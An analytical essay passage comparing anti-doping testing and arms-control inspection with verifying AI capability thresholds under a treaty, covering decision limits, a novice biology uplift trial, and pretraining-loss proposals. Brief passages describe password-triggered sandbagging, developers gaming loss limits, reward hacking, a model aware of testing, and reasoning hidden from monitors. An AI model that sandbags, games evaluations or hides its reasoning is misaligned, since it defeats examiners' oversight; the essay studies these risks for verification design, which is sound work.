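All these methods test only the model that a developer presents, so they cannot show that the developer has no better one. An athlete has only one body to sample, but a developer may have several models and may use the strongest internally long before the public hears of it. METR could place unreleased Anthropic models on its timeline because Anthropic told METR when most employees had gained access to them.

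Fingerprints also don't reveal a flaw that was in the weights from the start. If a developer trained its model to underperform unless it saw a password, the fingerprint would be of that sandbagging model, and FlashProve would correctly prove that it had given the answers. Similarly, a company that fingerprints its logs every day cannot rewrite them later without detection, but it can leave something out before it takes that day's fingerprint.

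A treaty could narrow the gap by requiring developers to register the fingerprint of every large model at fixed points in training. Inspectors could then compare the register with records of computing use and ask about any large use that the registered models didn't account for. This would again require the hardware monitoring that supporters of the arms-control view favour, but in support of a capability test. Employees could also expose an unregistered model if the treaty protected them.

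### Measuring the effect of custody

Nobody knows how often a developer's control of the evidence changes a finding. Researchers could start with the November redactions, giving one group of specialists METR's public report and another, bound to secrecy, the full version. Both groups would estimate how likely it was that Anthropic's models had crossed the early warning threshold by 15 July. If their answers were similar, redaction would mostly affect public trust. If they disagreed sharply, a treaty could not rely on summaries that the developer had edited. Byrne's committee could run a rough version of this comparison if Anthropic gave it the full report.

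Studying deliberate concealment would need a different experiment, in which a developer agreed to cheat. In trials chosen at random, it would serve a weaker model, add a hidden limit or withhold an unfavourable record. Some examiners would have ordinary access, while others would also have fingerprints, proofs and an enclave. The organisers would count how often each group noticed the cheating and how often it accused the developer in an honest trial. If examiners using the technical methods caught nearly every substitution and hidden limit, that would be good evidence for the selective view as applied to tests on a sealed copy.

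Some trials should also include a stronger model that the developer never mentions, with genuine computing records for the examiners to search. If the examiners usually missed it, any finding under a treaty would apply only to the models a state chose to declare.

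## A banned substance can be identified, but a capability has to be defined

Even if a state declares all its models, hands over the right weights and accepts a common testing protocol, examiners still need a definition of the capability they are testing for. Anti-doping chemists rarely have this problem, because the Prohibited List mostly names molecules, whose physical properties any competent laboratory can measure.

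### How a laboratory identifies a substance

The analyst sends an extract of the athlete's urine through a narrow column. Compounds travel through it at different speeds, so each comes out at a characteristic time. A mass spectrometer then gives the molecules an electric charge, breaks them into fragments and measures the fragments' masses. Stanozolol, a synthetic steroid, yields the same fragments in roughly the same proportions in every laboratory. The analyst runs a reference sample alongside the athlete's and reports a match only if the times and fragments agree within set tolerances. Laboratories agree on what stanozolol is, even though they may differ over whether a faint signal is clear enough.

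Under French Business Law's English version of *Article R232-43 of the French Sports Code*, any quantity of a banned substance is a violation unless WADA has set a decision limit for it. That is reasonable for stanozolol, which the body doesn't make and athletes may not take in any dose.

Even this rule needs some human judgement. Instruments now detect such small traces that it is harder to tell doping from accidental exposure (Thevis, 2024). WADA has therefore set minimum reporting levels for some substances, and laboratories do not report findings below them. The substances include growth promoters and certain diuretics, according to LawInSport's *WADA releases four laboratory technical documents for 2022*. Someone had to choose those levels, but WADA can write each one as a concentration that every laboratory can apply.

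### Decision limits and guard bands

A few drugs are allowed up to a limit. Salbutamol, a common asthma drug, is the usual example. An athlete may inhale up to 1,600 micrograms over 24 hours, and no more than 600 in any eight hours, according to the South African Institute for Drug-Free Sport's *Duoasma Inhaler*. The laboratory cannot measure how much the athlete inhaled, so it measures the drug's concentration in the urine, which has a threshold of 1,000 nanograms per millilitre.

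Measurements vary slightly, so WADA adds an allowance called a guard band:

decision limit = threshold + 1.645 × standard uncertainty

The standard uncertainty describes how widely repeated measurements would spread around the true value. If the errors follow a bell curve, 95% of results fall below the true value plus 1.645 standard uncertainties. An athlete exactly at the threshold would therefore exceed the limit through measurement error at most one time in twenty.

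WADA's *Izšķiršanas robežas apstiprinātā sliekšņa vielu daudzuma noteikšanai* (2019), the Latvian edition of its technical document on decision limits, allows a standard uncertainty of 100 for salbutamol. The formula gives 1,000 + 1.645 × 100 = 1,164.5. WADA rounds this up to two significant figures, as Sports Integrity Initiative's *The trouble with Ostarine* explains, so the decision limit is 1,200. A case today would use the newer edition, which DSHS Köln's *Decision limits for doping substances* dates to 1 January 2026.

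WADA mostly takes its uncertainty figures from proficiency tests across many laboratories, so the guard band already covers ordinary differences between them. Each laboratory must show that its own uncertainty is no larger than the maximum allowed. It averages three measurements and rounds the result down before comparing it with the limit. If the result falls between the threshold and the decision limit, the laboratory reports it as negative but recommends that the anti-doping organisation consider it when planning future tests.

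The guard band allows for errors in measuring the concentration, but it cannot correct a poorly chosen threshold. The IOC adopted the salbutamol threshold in 2001 after a study done for another purpose, and some athletes have exceeded it after inhaling no more than the permitted dose. The rules therefore let an athlete try to show, in a controlled study, that a permitted dose could have produced the result. Testers measure the concentration, which is not quite the same as measuring the dose the rule limits. This is a small version of the main problem in AI, where the quantity examiners can measure also differs from the one the rule is about.

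### Thresholds written in words

Developers usually describe their thresholds in words. The Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' joint body, gives the typical example of a model that could help people "with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy CBRN weapons" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Some frameworks add that the help must be "significant" or something similar.

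An examiner has to decide what almost every part of that sentence means. Does a biology student count as having a basic technical background, or does the phrase cover only people who have never used a pipette? Is "help" measured against a search engine, or against the AI models already free to download? Must the users finish a weapon, or is getting through the hardest step enough? Two competent examiners could answer these questions differently and reach opposite findings about the same model.

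Most tests measure something much narrower than whether a model gives novices significant uplift. Suppose a model answers 70% of a set of difficult virology questions, and specialists answer 40%. The examiner can conclude that the model knows a lot of virology. To conclude that it gives novices significant uplift, the examiner must also assume that novices would ask useful questions, recognise wrong answers and carry out the instructions by hand. The questions cannot test any of those assumptions. Somebody must also decide how much improvement counts as significant, which is partly a judgement about how much extra risk a society will accept.

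### A biology trial with 153 novices

Examiners can avoid some of these assumptions by measuring uplift directly. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues did this in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025 (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 access to leading AI models and the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology questions.

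The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They attempted five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus common in gene therapy research. Nobody gave them a protocol or told them which materials to use. The main measure of success was completing the three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus.

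Four people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), so the trial did not show that AI helped novices finish. But the AI group did better at several earlier stages. In that group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. More of them also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI multiplied a novice's chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

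If a treaty had defined significant uplift as a doubling of novices' success, the trial would not have shown whether AI met that definition. The range includes a doubling, no effect and a slightly harmful effect. Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to finish, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. By a standard power calculation, an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% would require at least 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as they had.

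The choice of pass mark mattered too. After the trial, but before they knew who had used AI, Hong and colleagues lowered the amount of virus required for success by a factor of five, because the experimental conditions had made the original target unrealistic. Their reason was good, and they could not have known which group would benefit. In a dispute between states, though, the losing side would ask why the pass mark had changed.

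Hong and colleagues warn that benchmarks may overstate how much a model helps a novice. The models in their trial had outperformed experts on written biology tests, yet both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The warning is useful for anyone estimating uplift from test scores, but the trial provides little evidence about how dangerous the models of late 2026 are, because they are much stronger than the ones tested. Hong and colleagues also caution against treating their result as a worst case. They published six months after the trial ended, when developers had already released several newer models, and a regulator deciding whether to allow a release could not wait that long.

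### Pretraining loss as a common yardstick

A single number that examiners can calculate in hours has obvious appeal, and every developer already measures one, pretraining loss. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should use it to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards.

Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next token in vast amounts of text. Researchers measure its loss by giving it text it has not seen and recording the probability it assigned to each token that came next. They take the negative logarithm of each probability and average the results, so better predictions give a lower loss. Perplexity expresses the same information on another scale. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have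 a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

Pachocki proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning. He expected further transformative abilities to appear when OpenAI's loss reached about 0.68 to 0.70. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the exchange, puts the November loss of OpenAI's best internal model at 0.732. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, estimate that OpenAI's loss has been falling by about 0.156 a year since early 2026, roughly seven times faster than before. At that rate, it would fall from 0.732 to 0.70 in under three months.

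Loss is a useful measure of capability, and in some respects it is the closest thing AI has to the concentration of a banned substance. It reflects many abilities at once, including some that nobody has thought to test for, and developers can measure it before the later stages of training. It also keeps falling after models have solved every problem on an ordinary benchmark.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but argued that loss is a poor basis for a limit, mainly because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. The table gives the figures that 机器之心 reports from his post. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch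 Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores higher on this index. A guard band would not have helped, because even a more precise measurement of loss would miss what reinforcement learning added. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Kaplan concludes a model's loss sets a minimum for its capabilities but not a maximum.

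Anthropic's losses in the table are much lower than OpenAI's, but they can't be compared directly because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Companies also divide text into tokens differently. GPT-3 used about 50,000 distinct tokens and GPT-4 about 100,000, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word, which makes each token easier to predict and lowers the loss per token. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this would not be hard. Measuring loss per character on one agreed, secret collection of text would remove much of the difference.

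### Limits that move progress elsewhere

Even if loss were measured more fairly, developers would still have reasons to work around the limit. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart’s law* states the law as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Kaplan describes several ways for a developer to make its loss look worse without making the finished model less useful, such as changing how it adjusts the learning rate near the end of pretraining. Customers don't buy a model for its loss, so the company gives up almost nothing by doing this. To make a finished model score worse on a capability index, a developer would have to sell a worse product or cheat on the test.

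Zach Stein-Perlman, who favours limits on computing power, commented on Manheim's post that loss would surely be easy to raise while barely harming the abilities that matter. Manheim thought loss was harder to manipulate than most alternatives, unless a developer deliberately sabotaged its result on a known collection of text. A treaty would have to assume that some developers might do that.

A developer that followed the rule honestly could also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which the limit would not cover. Kaplan thinks this could be more dangerous. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of practice environments, and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to pursue high scores instead of doing what its users want. In Anthropic's automated audits, models with stronger pretraining misbehaved slightly less (3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5, 2.67 for Claude Fable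 5.2). Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also seemed to be the most aware that it was being tested.

Pachocki is worried about a different danger, that models with better pretraining can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor. If that is the main worry, limiting loss makes more sense than Kaplan's comparison suggests, because o3's higher score came from training that left its loss almost unchanged. The two scientists therefore disagree partly about which capability a threshold should limit, and no measurement can settle that.

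Limits on computing power have a similar weakness. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most capable, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, according to 机器之心. That figure is the threshold for a frontier model under California and New York law. Caputo (2025) had warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that rules based on the scale of pretraining would weaken as developers found other ways to improve their models. Supporters of the arms-control view could count operations precisely and still misclassify a model.

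Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measures of capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators working inside the companies would check them. Pachocki's phrase "and other measurements" could include the added measures, so the two proposals are fairly similar.

The capability index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together, according to the reference page *Epoch AI*. Anthropic's version draws on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. A rival government would have no reason to accept a score from tests that one company had chosen and kept private. If a treaty used the index, the parties would have to agree on the benchmarks, which would reopen the argument over what counts as a dangerous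 capability.

### A decision limit for an AI test

Suppose negotiators settle that argument by agreeing on a pool of hacking tasks and ruling that a model crosses the threshold if it can complete more than 50% of them. An examiner draws 100 tasks at random. If the model's true success rate is 50%, the standard uncertainty from sampling is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100), or 5 percentage points. WADA's formula then gives a decision limit of 50 + 1.645 × 5, or about 58.2%.

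Laboratories would also differ in how well they brought out the model's ability. Suppose these differences have a standard uncertainty of 10 points. Independent uncertainties combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the total is √(5² + 10²), or about 11.2 points, and the decision limit rises to 68.4%. The 10-point figure is an assumption, since nobody has run the proficiency tests needed to measure it.

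A treaty that favoured caution would instead subtract the guard band from the threshold and treat a model as having crossed the threshold unless the examiners were confident that it had not.

| What the examiners allow for | Limit if the developer gets the benefit of the doubt | Limit if caution does |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error with 100 tasks | 58.2% | 41.8% |
| The same, plus differences between laboratories | 68.4% | 31.6% |
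| Differences between laboratories, with 10,000 tasks | 66.5% | 33.5% |

When laboratories differ by this much, adding tasks barely reduces the uncertainty. But if four laboratories tested the model independently, each with its own sample of tasks, averaging their results would halve the total uncertainty and lower the upper limit to 59.2%. They would also need to use different methods, because averaging cannot remove a mistake they all share.

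WADA's formula also assumes that results are as likely to be too high as too low. In AI testing, poor elicitation usually makes them too low, which already favours the developer, and a guard band in the developer's favour would add a second allowance. The formula also takes the pool of tasks as given. It measures how the score would vary with other tasks from that pool, but not whether success on them would let anyone break into a real power station.

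### Who should bear the doubt

Anti-doping gives athletes the benefit of the doubt about measurements. A false finding can end a career, while a missed one usually deprives other athletes of a fair result. Developers can make a similar argument. A mistaken finding might keep a useful model from hospitals or from people defending computer networks. A cautious limit of 31.6% is also far below the 50% the parties agreed to, and a model with a true success rate of 40% would exceed it in about three tests out of four. A government could use such a limit to hold back a competitor's models without showing that they were dangerous.

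The case for caution starts from the harm a missed model could do. With a decision limit of 68.4%, a model whose true rate was 60% would be missed about three times out of four. If its weights were already public, nobody could correct the mistake. Strangers would bear the harm, whereas a false alarm would mostly hurt the developer and its customers.

A developer, unlike an athlete, can make its own test less precise. If greater uncertainty raised the limit, the developer would benefit from obstructing the examiners, whereas lowering the limit would give it a reason to offer better access and pay for more testing. A fixed maximum uncertainty, like WADA's, would reduce both effects, and a test that exceeded it would not count.

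On balance, the limit should depend on the consequences of exceeding it. After a result above 31.6%, the developer could have to protect the weights better and allow a second round of tests, since those precautions do little harm if the alarm is false. A ban or a long delay could require a result above 68.4%. WADA already does something similar when a laboratory reports a result just over the threshold as negative but recommends further testing. A large share of models would still fall between the two limits, and governments that feared a rapid catastrophe would reasonably want the stronger measures to start at a lower percentage.

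### The Athlete Biological Passport

One objection to this contrast is that anti-doping doesn't always identify a substance. The Athlete Biological Passport, which WADA introduced in 2009, records an athlete's blood values over several years and can support a ban even when no laboratory has found a drug.

The method looks for the effects of doping. The hormone EPO makes the body produce more red blood cells, which carry oxygen. When an athlete stops taking it, the blood still has many red cells, but few of them are young because the body makes few new ones. Analysts combine the two signs in a score by taking the haemoglobin level in grams per litre and subtracting 60 times the square root of the percentage of young red cells. An athlete with 150 grams and 1% young cells scores 90. With 165 grams and 0.25%, the same athlete would later score 135.

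Software uses the athlete's earlier results to predict a normal range and flags values that fall outside it. Experts then review the profile without knowing the athlete's name. They consider explanations other than doping, such as illness or training at altitude, and a case normally goes forward only if three experts agree that doping is the likely cause.

This is a good objection because it shows that a system can reach binding decisions through statistics and expert judgement. Full-transfer supporters could fairly ask why AI examiners should need anything better. But the experts in doping cases are inferring whether an event, such as a transfusion, happened. Researchers can measure how often the method detects such events by giving volunteers EPO or returning their own stored blood to them. An uplift threshold concerns what many different people could do with a model in future, and researchers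 cannot ask them to build weapons to check a prediction.

The Passport also works because a healthy athlete's blood is fairly stable. An AI developer expects each new model to be much better than the last, so a jump in scores is ordinary progress. Examiners could still use a record of test results across a developer's models to decide when to look more closely, but they could not conclude from it that a model had crossed a threshold unless someone had first defined that threshold in terms of the scores.

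### Checking scores against uplift

Researchers could test whether scores can ever serve the purpose that a urine concentration serves for salbutamol. They would choose about ten models that differ in strength and in how they were trained. Several teams would predict from test scores alone which models would at least double novices' success on a harmless laboratory task. A randomised trial would then measure the uplift from each model.

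The task would have to be easier than the one in Hong and colleagues' trial. If about 30% of novices could complete it unaided, roughly 30 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Ten models could share one comparison group, so the whole trial would need fewer than 400 volunteers. But an easier task would resemble weapon-making less closely.

If the scores predicted uplift well, including for models trained in new ways, negotiators could write the threshold as a score and let developers challenge it with a trial of their own. That would favour full transfer for this type of capability. If the predictions failed whenever training methods changed, as predictions from loss did when reinforcement learning improved, a treaty would need new trials or expert judgement for each generation of models.

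A cheaper study could examine the wording. Researchers would give the same verbal threshold to expert groups from several countries and ask each to write a test and a pass mark. One laboratory would then run all the tests on the same models. If different tests still put the same model on different sides of the threshold, negotiators would know that better measurement could not settle their disputes until they agreed on what the words meant.

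## Athletes can be banned, but states must agree to be judged

A clear definition and an accurate test would still not settle a dispute unless the losing side had to accept the result. Athletes have to accept it because anyone who enters a competition covered by the Code agrees to its rules and tribunals as a condition of entry. The main penalty for breaking those rules is exclusion from competition. In 2018, in a case brought by the German speed skater Claudia Pechstein, the European Court of Human Rights found that she had not freely consented to arbitration at CAS, because her only alternative was to give up her profession. The court still allowed sports bodies to require arbitration, provided the tribunal was fair.

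Nobody can put a powerful state in Pechstein's position. An athlete who rejects the rules loses the chance to compete, but a state that stays out of an AI agreement keeps its models, chips and engineers, and may gain ground on the states that join. A state that does join can later refuse an inspection, withdraw, shield its developers or retaliate against its accusers, and the other parties can't ban it from competing as they could an athlete.

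### How WADA reaches a government

WADA is a private foundation under Swiss law. Sports bodies and national anti-doping agencies sign its Code, but governments do not, so when WADA suspects a government of protecting dopers, it brings a case against that country's anti-doping agency.

The World Anti-Doping Agency's *International Standard for Code Compliance by Signatories* (2025), which takes effect in January 2027, sets out the procedure. WADA's staff first give the signatory agency a deadline to correct the fault. If it doesn't, an independent committee reviews the case and may recommend a formal charge, which WADA's Executive Committee has to approve. An agency that disputes the charge or the proposed penalty can have CAS decide. WADA therefore doesn't rule on the charges it brings, whereas the US Commerce Department both made the accusation and ruled on it in the Fable 5 dispute.

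Russia gave this system its hardest test. In 2016, Richard McLaren, an investigator appointed by WADA, reported that the Russian sports ministry had directed the manipulation of test results with help from the FSB, the security service. When a sample's first screening at the Moscow laboratory suggested doping, officials identified the athlete, and a deputy minister decided whether to protect them.

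WADA later required the Russian agency, RUSADA, to deliver the laboratory's original data. WADA already had a copy of the laboratory's database from a whistle-blower, and it alleged that someone had altered the version it collected in January 2019. RUSADA denied any manipulation and argued that it would not have been responsible in any case.

The panel ruled against RUSADA in December 2020. According to the Court of Arbitration for Sport's *World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) v. Russian Anti-Doping Agency (RUSADA)* (2020), a signatory that fails to deliver what the rules require cannot avoid responsibility by blaming public authorities. This applies to an organisation the same strict liability that athletes face. The arbitrators needed only to find non-compliance more likely than not, a lower standard of proof than in an athlete's case.

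The panel then reduced the penalty, imposing two years of restrictions instead of the four WADA had requested. It admitted any Russian athlete who was not already suspended, while WADA had wanted to admit only those who could show that the scandal did not implicate them. It also allowed the word "Russia" on uniforms, which WADA had wanted removed, if the words "neutral athlete" were equally prominent. Russia could not host or bid for the Olympics or world championships during the two years, and its ministers could not attend them unless the host country's leader invited them.

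The arbitrators explained in the Court of Arbitration for Sport's *CAS Decision in the Arbitration WADA v. RUSADA* (2020) that the rules limited their powers and that they wanted to encourage the next generation of Russian athletes to compete cleanly. They warned against reading the lighter penalty as approval of what RUSADA or the Russian authorities had done. Before the ruling, Travis Tygart, who heads the American anti-doping agency, USADA, accused WADA and the International Olympic Committee (IOC) of giving in to Russian pressure. In *Statement from USADA CEO Travis T. Tygart*, he hoped that CAS would not do the same.

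Neither side appealed. According to Sport Resolutions' *WADA confirms it did not appeal CAS decision*, WADA's lawyers had unanimously advised that an appeal would serve no useful purpose, and the Swiss court could have reviewed only procedural matters. The Russian Olympic Committee's *The ROC accepts RUSADA's position with understanding* reports that RUSADA kept working with WADA to regain its status.

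By late 2023, the Moscow data had contributed to more than 220 sanctions, but WADA and RUSADA were back at CAS, this time over a Russian sports law, eNCA reported. RUSADA answered in its *Position of the Russian Anti-Doping Agency* that it was not a governmental body and could not make laws. That was a fair point, and it shows the limit of WADA's method. CAS could punish Russian sport and order RUSADA to look for the missing data, but it could not order the Russian government to produce the data or change the law.

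### The Chinese swimmers and the American dues

The United States, which had wanted WADA to be tougher on Russia, clashed with it over the 23 Chinese swimmers. In *Testimony of Dr. Rahul Gupta*, Gupta (2025), who had sat on WADA's Executive Committee as the White House's drug policy director, told a Senate subcommittee that members of the committee learned about the positive tests from a newspaper in April 2024. He accused WADA of accepting China's claim of accidental contamination without an independent investigation.

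WADA responded that its scientists could not disprove contamination and that outside lawyers advised against an appeal. Eric Cottier, a Swiss prosecutor whom WADA asked to review the case, concluded in 2024 that WADA's decision not to appeal was reasonable and found no favouritism towards China. Gupta questioned Cottier's independence because of his ties to WADA, and objected that WADA had made his review too narrow. An outsider can accept that the decision was scientifically defensible and still think WADA should have told its own committee.

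Gupta then asked WADA for six commitments in return for the American dues. They included an independent audit, consultation with the Executive Committee before major decisions and a guarantee that the United States would keep its seat on that committee. WADA refused to attach conditions to membership fees, so he withheld $3.6 million. The United States then lost its seat. According to the Xinhua report *WADA tightens Olympic anti-doping rules despite US opposition* (2026), this happened automatically, but Gupta called it a power grab by WADA.

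The Trump administration has continued to withhold the dues, and the debt reached $11.4 million by November 2026, according to Mile A Minute's *WADA's 2027 budget rises to $56.3 million* (2026). The IOC and the wider Olympic movement match government contributions, so each missing dollar can cost WADA two. The American dues for 2026 equal about 8% of that year's budget, and if WADA also lost the matching money, the loss could reach 15%. WADA has already cut research funding and left posts unfilled. Carveth (2026) reports in *WADA President Says Doping-Free Sport Does Not Exist* that WADA's risk committee now considers finances the agency's biggest risk.

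The latest dispute concerns the 2028 Los Angeles Olympics. In September 2026, WADA's Executive Committee unanimously barred a host country's agency from planning the tests or choosing which athletes to test at the Games. The White House had lobbied against the rule, arguing that it would raise costs and complicate the organisers' work. Tygart argued that the change would push aside independent national agencies and return control to sport. WADA's president replied that independence would reassure athletes and protect the national agencies from criticism.

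Both arguments have some merit. USADA is further removed from the sports business than a federation is, but a visiting athlete can reasonably object if the home country decides whom to test.

### Failure or endurance

Critics can point out that two powerful countries have defied WADA and faced few consequences. Russia's government never had to produce the original data, and American athletes still compete while their government withholds its dues. Other governments have also used money against sports bodies. Lund and Grohmann (2026), in *IOC defends Russian Olympic Committee reinstatement*, report that nine EU countries objected when, in July 2026, the IOC provisionally lifted a suspension it had imposed on Russia's Olympic committee over Ukraine. Their headline mentions calls for funding cuts.

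WADA's defenders can answer that the system has survived. By September, WADA had received 88% of the government dues for 2026, approved a larger budget for 2027, and adopted the rule for host countries despite American opposition. Laboratories still analyse samples, and bans still apply across borders. The IOC can also put pressure on the United States. According to Gupta, its contract for the 2034 Winter Olympics in Salt Lake City lets it withdraw the Games if American authorities do not respect WADA's "supreme authority", though nobody knows whether it would do so.

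Anti-doping is better described as enduring, but the reason is discouraging for AI. It can survive a quarrel with a large state because it can decide most cases without that state. A ban on a Kenyan runner stands whether or not the United States has paid its dues. If 88% of the parties complied with an AI treaty but the United States and China did not, the treaty would cover almost none of the most capable models.

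Supporters of full transfer could try to replace exclusion from sport with exclusion from markets. There is a precedent at the World Trade Organization, where a country that wins a dispute can gain permission to raise tariffs on the loser. But the organization's appeals body stopped functioning in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges. Market access would probably influence a country that buys its chips and models from abroad much more than one that makes its own.

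### Mistakes that nobody can reverse

A wrong doping verdict can end an innocent athlete's career or deprive a clean competitor of a medal. These harms are serious, but they fall on individuals, and an appeal can restore a title, though not lost years. After a wrong verdict on an AI model, a country could lose its technological lead or be left exposed to a rival with a dangerous capability.

Errors also fall on fewer parties in AI. Suppose one country's developers had ten models in a year that were exactly at a threshold, each with the one-in-twenty chance of a false finding that WADA's guard band allows. If the errors were independent, examiners would have a 40% chance of wrongly finding at least one model above the threshold. Sport spreads such errors over thousands of athletes from many countries, but under an AI treaty several might fall on one government.

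Delay would also be harmful. WADA filed its case against RUSADA on 9 January 2020 and received the ruling on 17 December, more than eleven months later. If the length of the tasks AI models can complete keeps doubling every four months, the best models would handle tasks about seven times as long by the end of such a case. A developer wrongly held back that long might never catch up.

If examiners wrongly clear a model, its weights may spread before anyone notices the mistake. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes, and a ten-gigabit-per-second connection can copy it in about eleven minutes. In *Proving the Negative*, an essay on arms control and AI, Daley (2026) argues that detecting a forbidden training run only after someone has copied the model provides information but no warning. Daley therefore wants monitoring during training and a quick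 way to challenge a suspicious result.

These risks give each government a reason to refuse in advance to be bound by verdicts, even if it expects most of them to be correct. They also give it a reason to want its rivals bound. A treaty has to offer every important party enough benefit from binding its rivals to outweigh the risk of being bound itself.

### From an inspector's finding to the Security Council

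The IAEA has worked within these limits for decades. A country that accepts its safeguards declares its nuclear material, and inspectors compare the declaration with what they find. The Director General reports any serious discrepancy to the 35-country Board of Governors. The Board can find the country in non-compliance, demand a remedy and report the country to the UN Security Council. The Council can impose sanctions, but any of its five permanent members can veto them.

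Iran's case shows where the process stalls. Since Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran has not let inspectors visit them, and nobody outside the country can account for its highly enriched uranium. In June 2026, the Board demanded access but did not refer the case to the Security Council, according to the Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026). On 1 September, the IAEA reported that it could not verify the sites or their material. Eight days later, the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to refer the case to the Council.

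According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council is unlikely to act on the referral because Russia and China voted against it and both have vetoes. After a similar referral in 2006, however, the Council ordered Iran to stop some nuclear work and later imposed sanctions. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) says that in November 2026, the only inspections the Director General could report for the previous quarter were at an undamaged power station.

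Nobody disputes that inspectors have been kept out of Iran's bombed sites. Iran says safe access is impossible after the attacks, while four Western governments say no technical obstacle remains. Even if an impartial tribunal settled that question, Iran could insist on a wider diplomatic agreement before admitting anyone, as its president has done.

The same route would be even less useful against the countries with the leading AI developers, the United States and China. Both are permanent members of the Council, so either could veto a resolution against itself. As *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes, the IAEA relies on states' consent and cannot enforce its findings alone, and an AI version would face the same constraint.

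### Inspection at another state's request

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has a more forceful procedure on paper. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its 41 member governments vote to do so within twelve hours.

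The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive in the country. It must take them to the site's perimeter within 36 hours of their arrival and let them inside within 108 hours. It may cover equipment, lock away papers and negotiate which rooms they enter, an arrangement known as managed access. If it denies them access to something, it must try to answer their suspicion another way. The inspection normally lasts no more than 84 hours. The Executive Council then considers the report, and may discuss whether the accusing state should pay for an abusive request.

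An AI treaty could copy the right to demand an inspection and the penalty for abusing it, but the timetable would need more work. A chemical plant is hard to clean completely in four and a half days, but that is more than enough time for an operator to copy a model elsewhere and delete the original. Inspectors would need logs that the operator could not rewrite, and some power to freeze the relevant computers before arriving.

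No state requested a challenge inspection during the convention's first 25 years. This fits the finding by Andersson Sundén and colleagues that governments avoid accusing a country with a powerful patron. They may also avoid accusing a country with a leading AI developer, since it may be a great power itself. Even good inspection rules cannot settle a dispute if no government will request an inspection.

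| | WADA and a national agency | IAEA | OPCW challenge inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the accusation | WADA | The Director General reports the problem to the Board | Another member state |
| Who decides | CAS, if the agency disputes the charge | 35 governments | 41 governments review the inspectors' report |
| What can follow | Loss of flags, hosting rights and places on committees | Referral to the Security Council | Loss of treaty rights, or referral to the UN in grave cases |
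| How a state can hold out | Its government is not a party to the case | It refuses access and relies on a veto | It relies on others not to accuse it |

### What researchers would take from these systems

Recent proposals for AI borrow more from inspectors' methods than from their institutions' powers. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate countries. The agency compares a government's declarations with inspectors' findings and outside sources such as scientific papers, so a false declaration has to pass several checks. Krawec thinks researchers could soon build a similar public database for AI without anyone's permission. She is less hopeful about complete inventories of data centre hardware, because these would need an authority that could compel companies to report.

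*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes adding intelligence-gathering and searches of offices and computers. An international judge could approve the searches, which would make AI inspection somewhat more like a court process, but the host country would still have to consent to the judge's appointment. Arms treaties such as New START also forbid each side from interfering with the other's satellites. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found such clauses only in treaties between two countries, and think an AI treaty among more countries should include them too.

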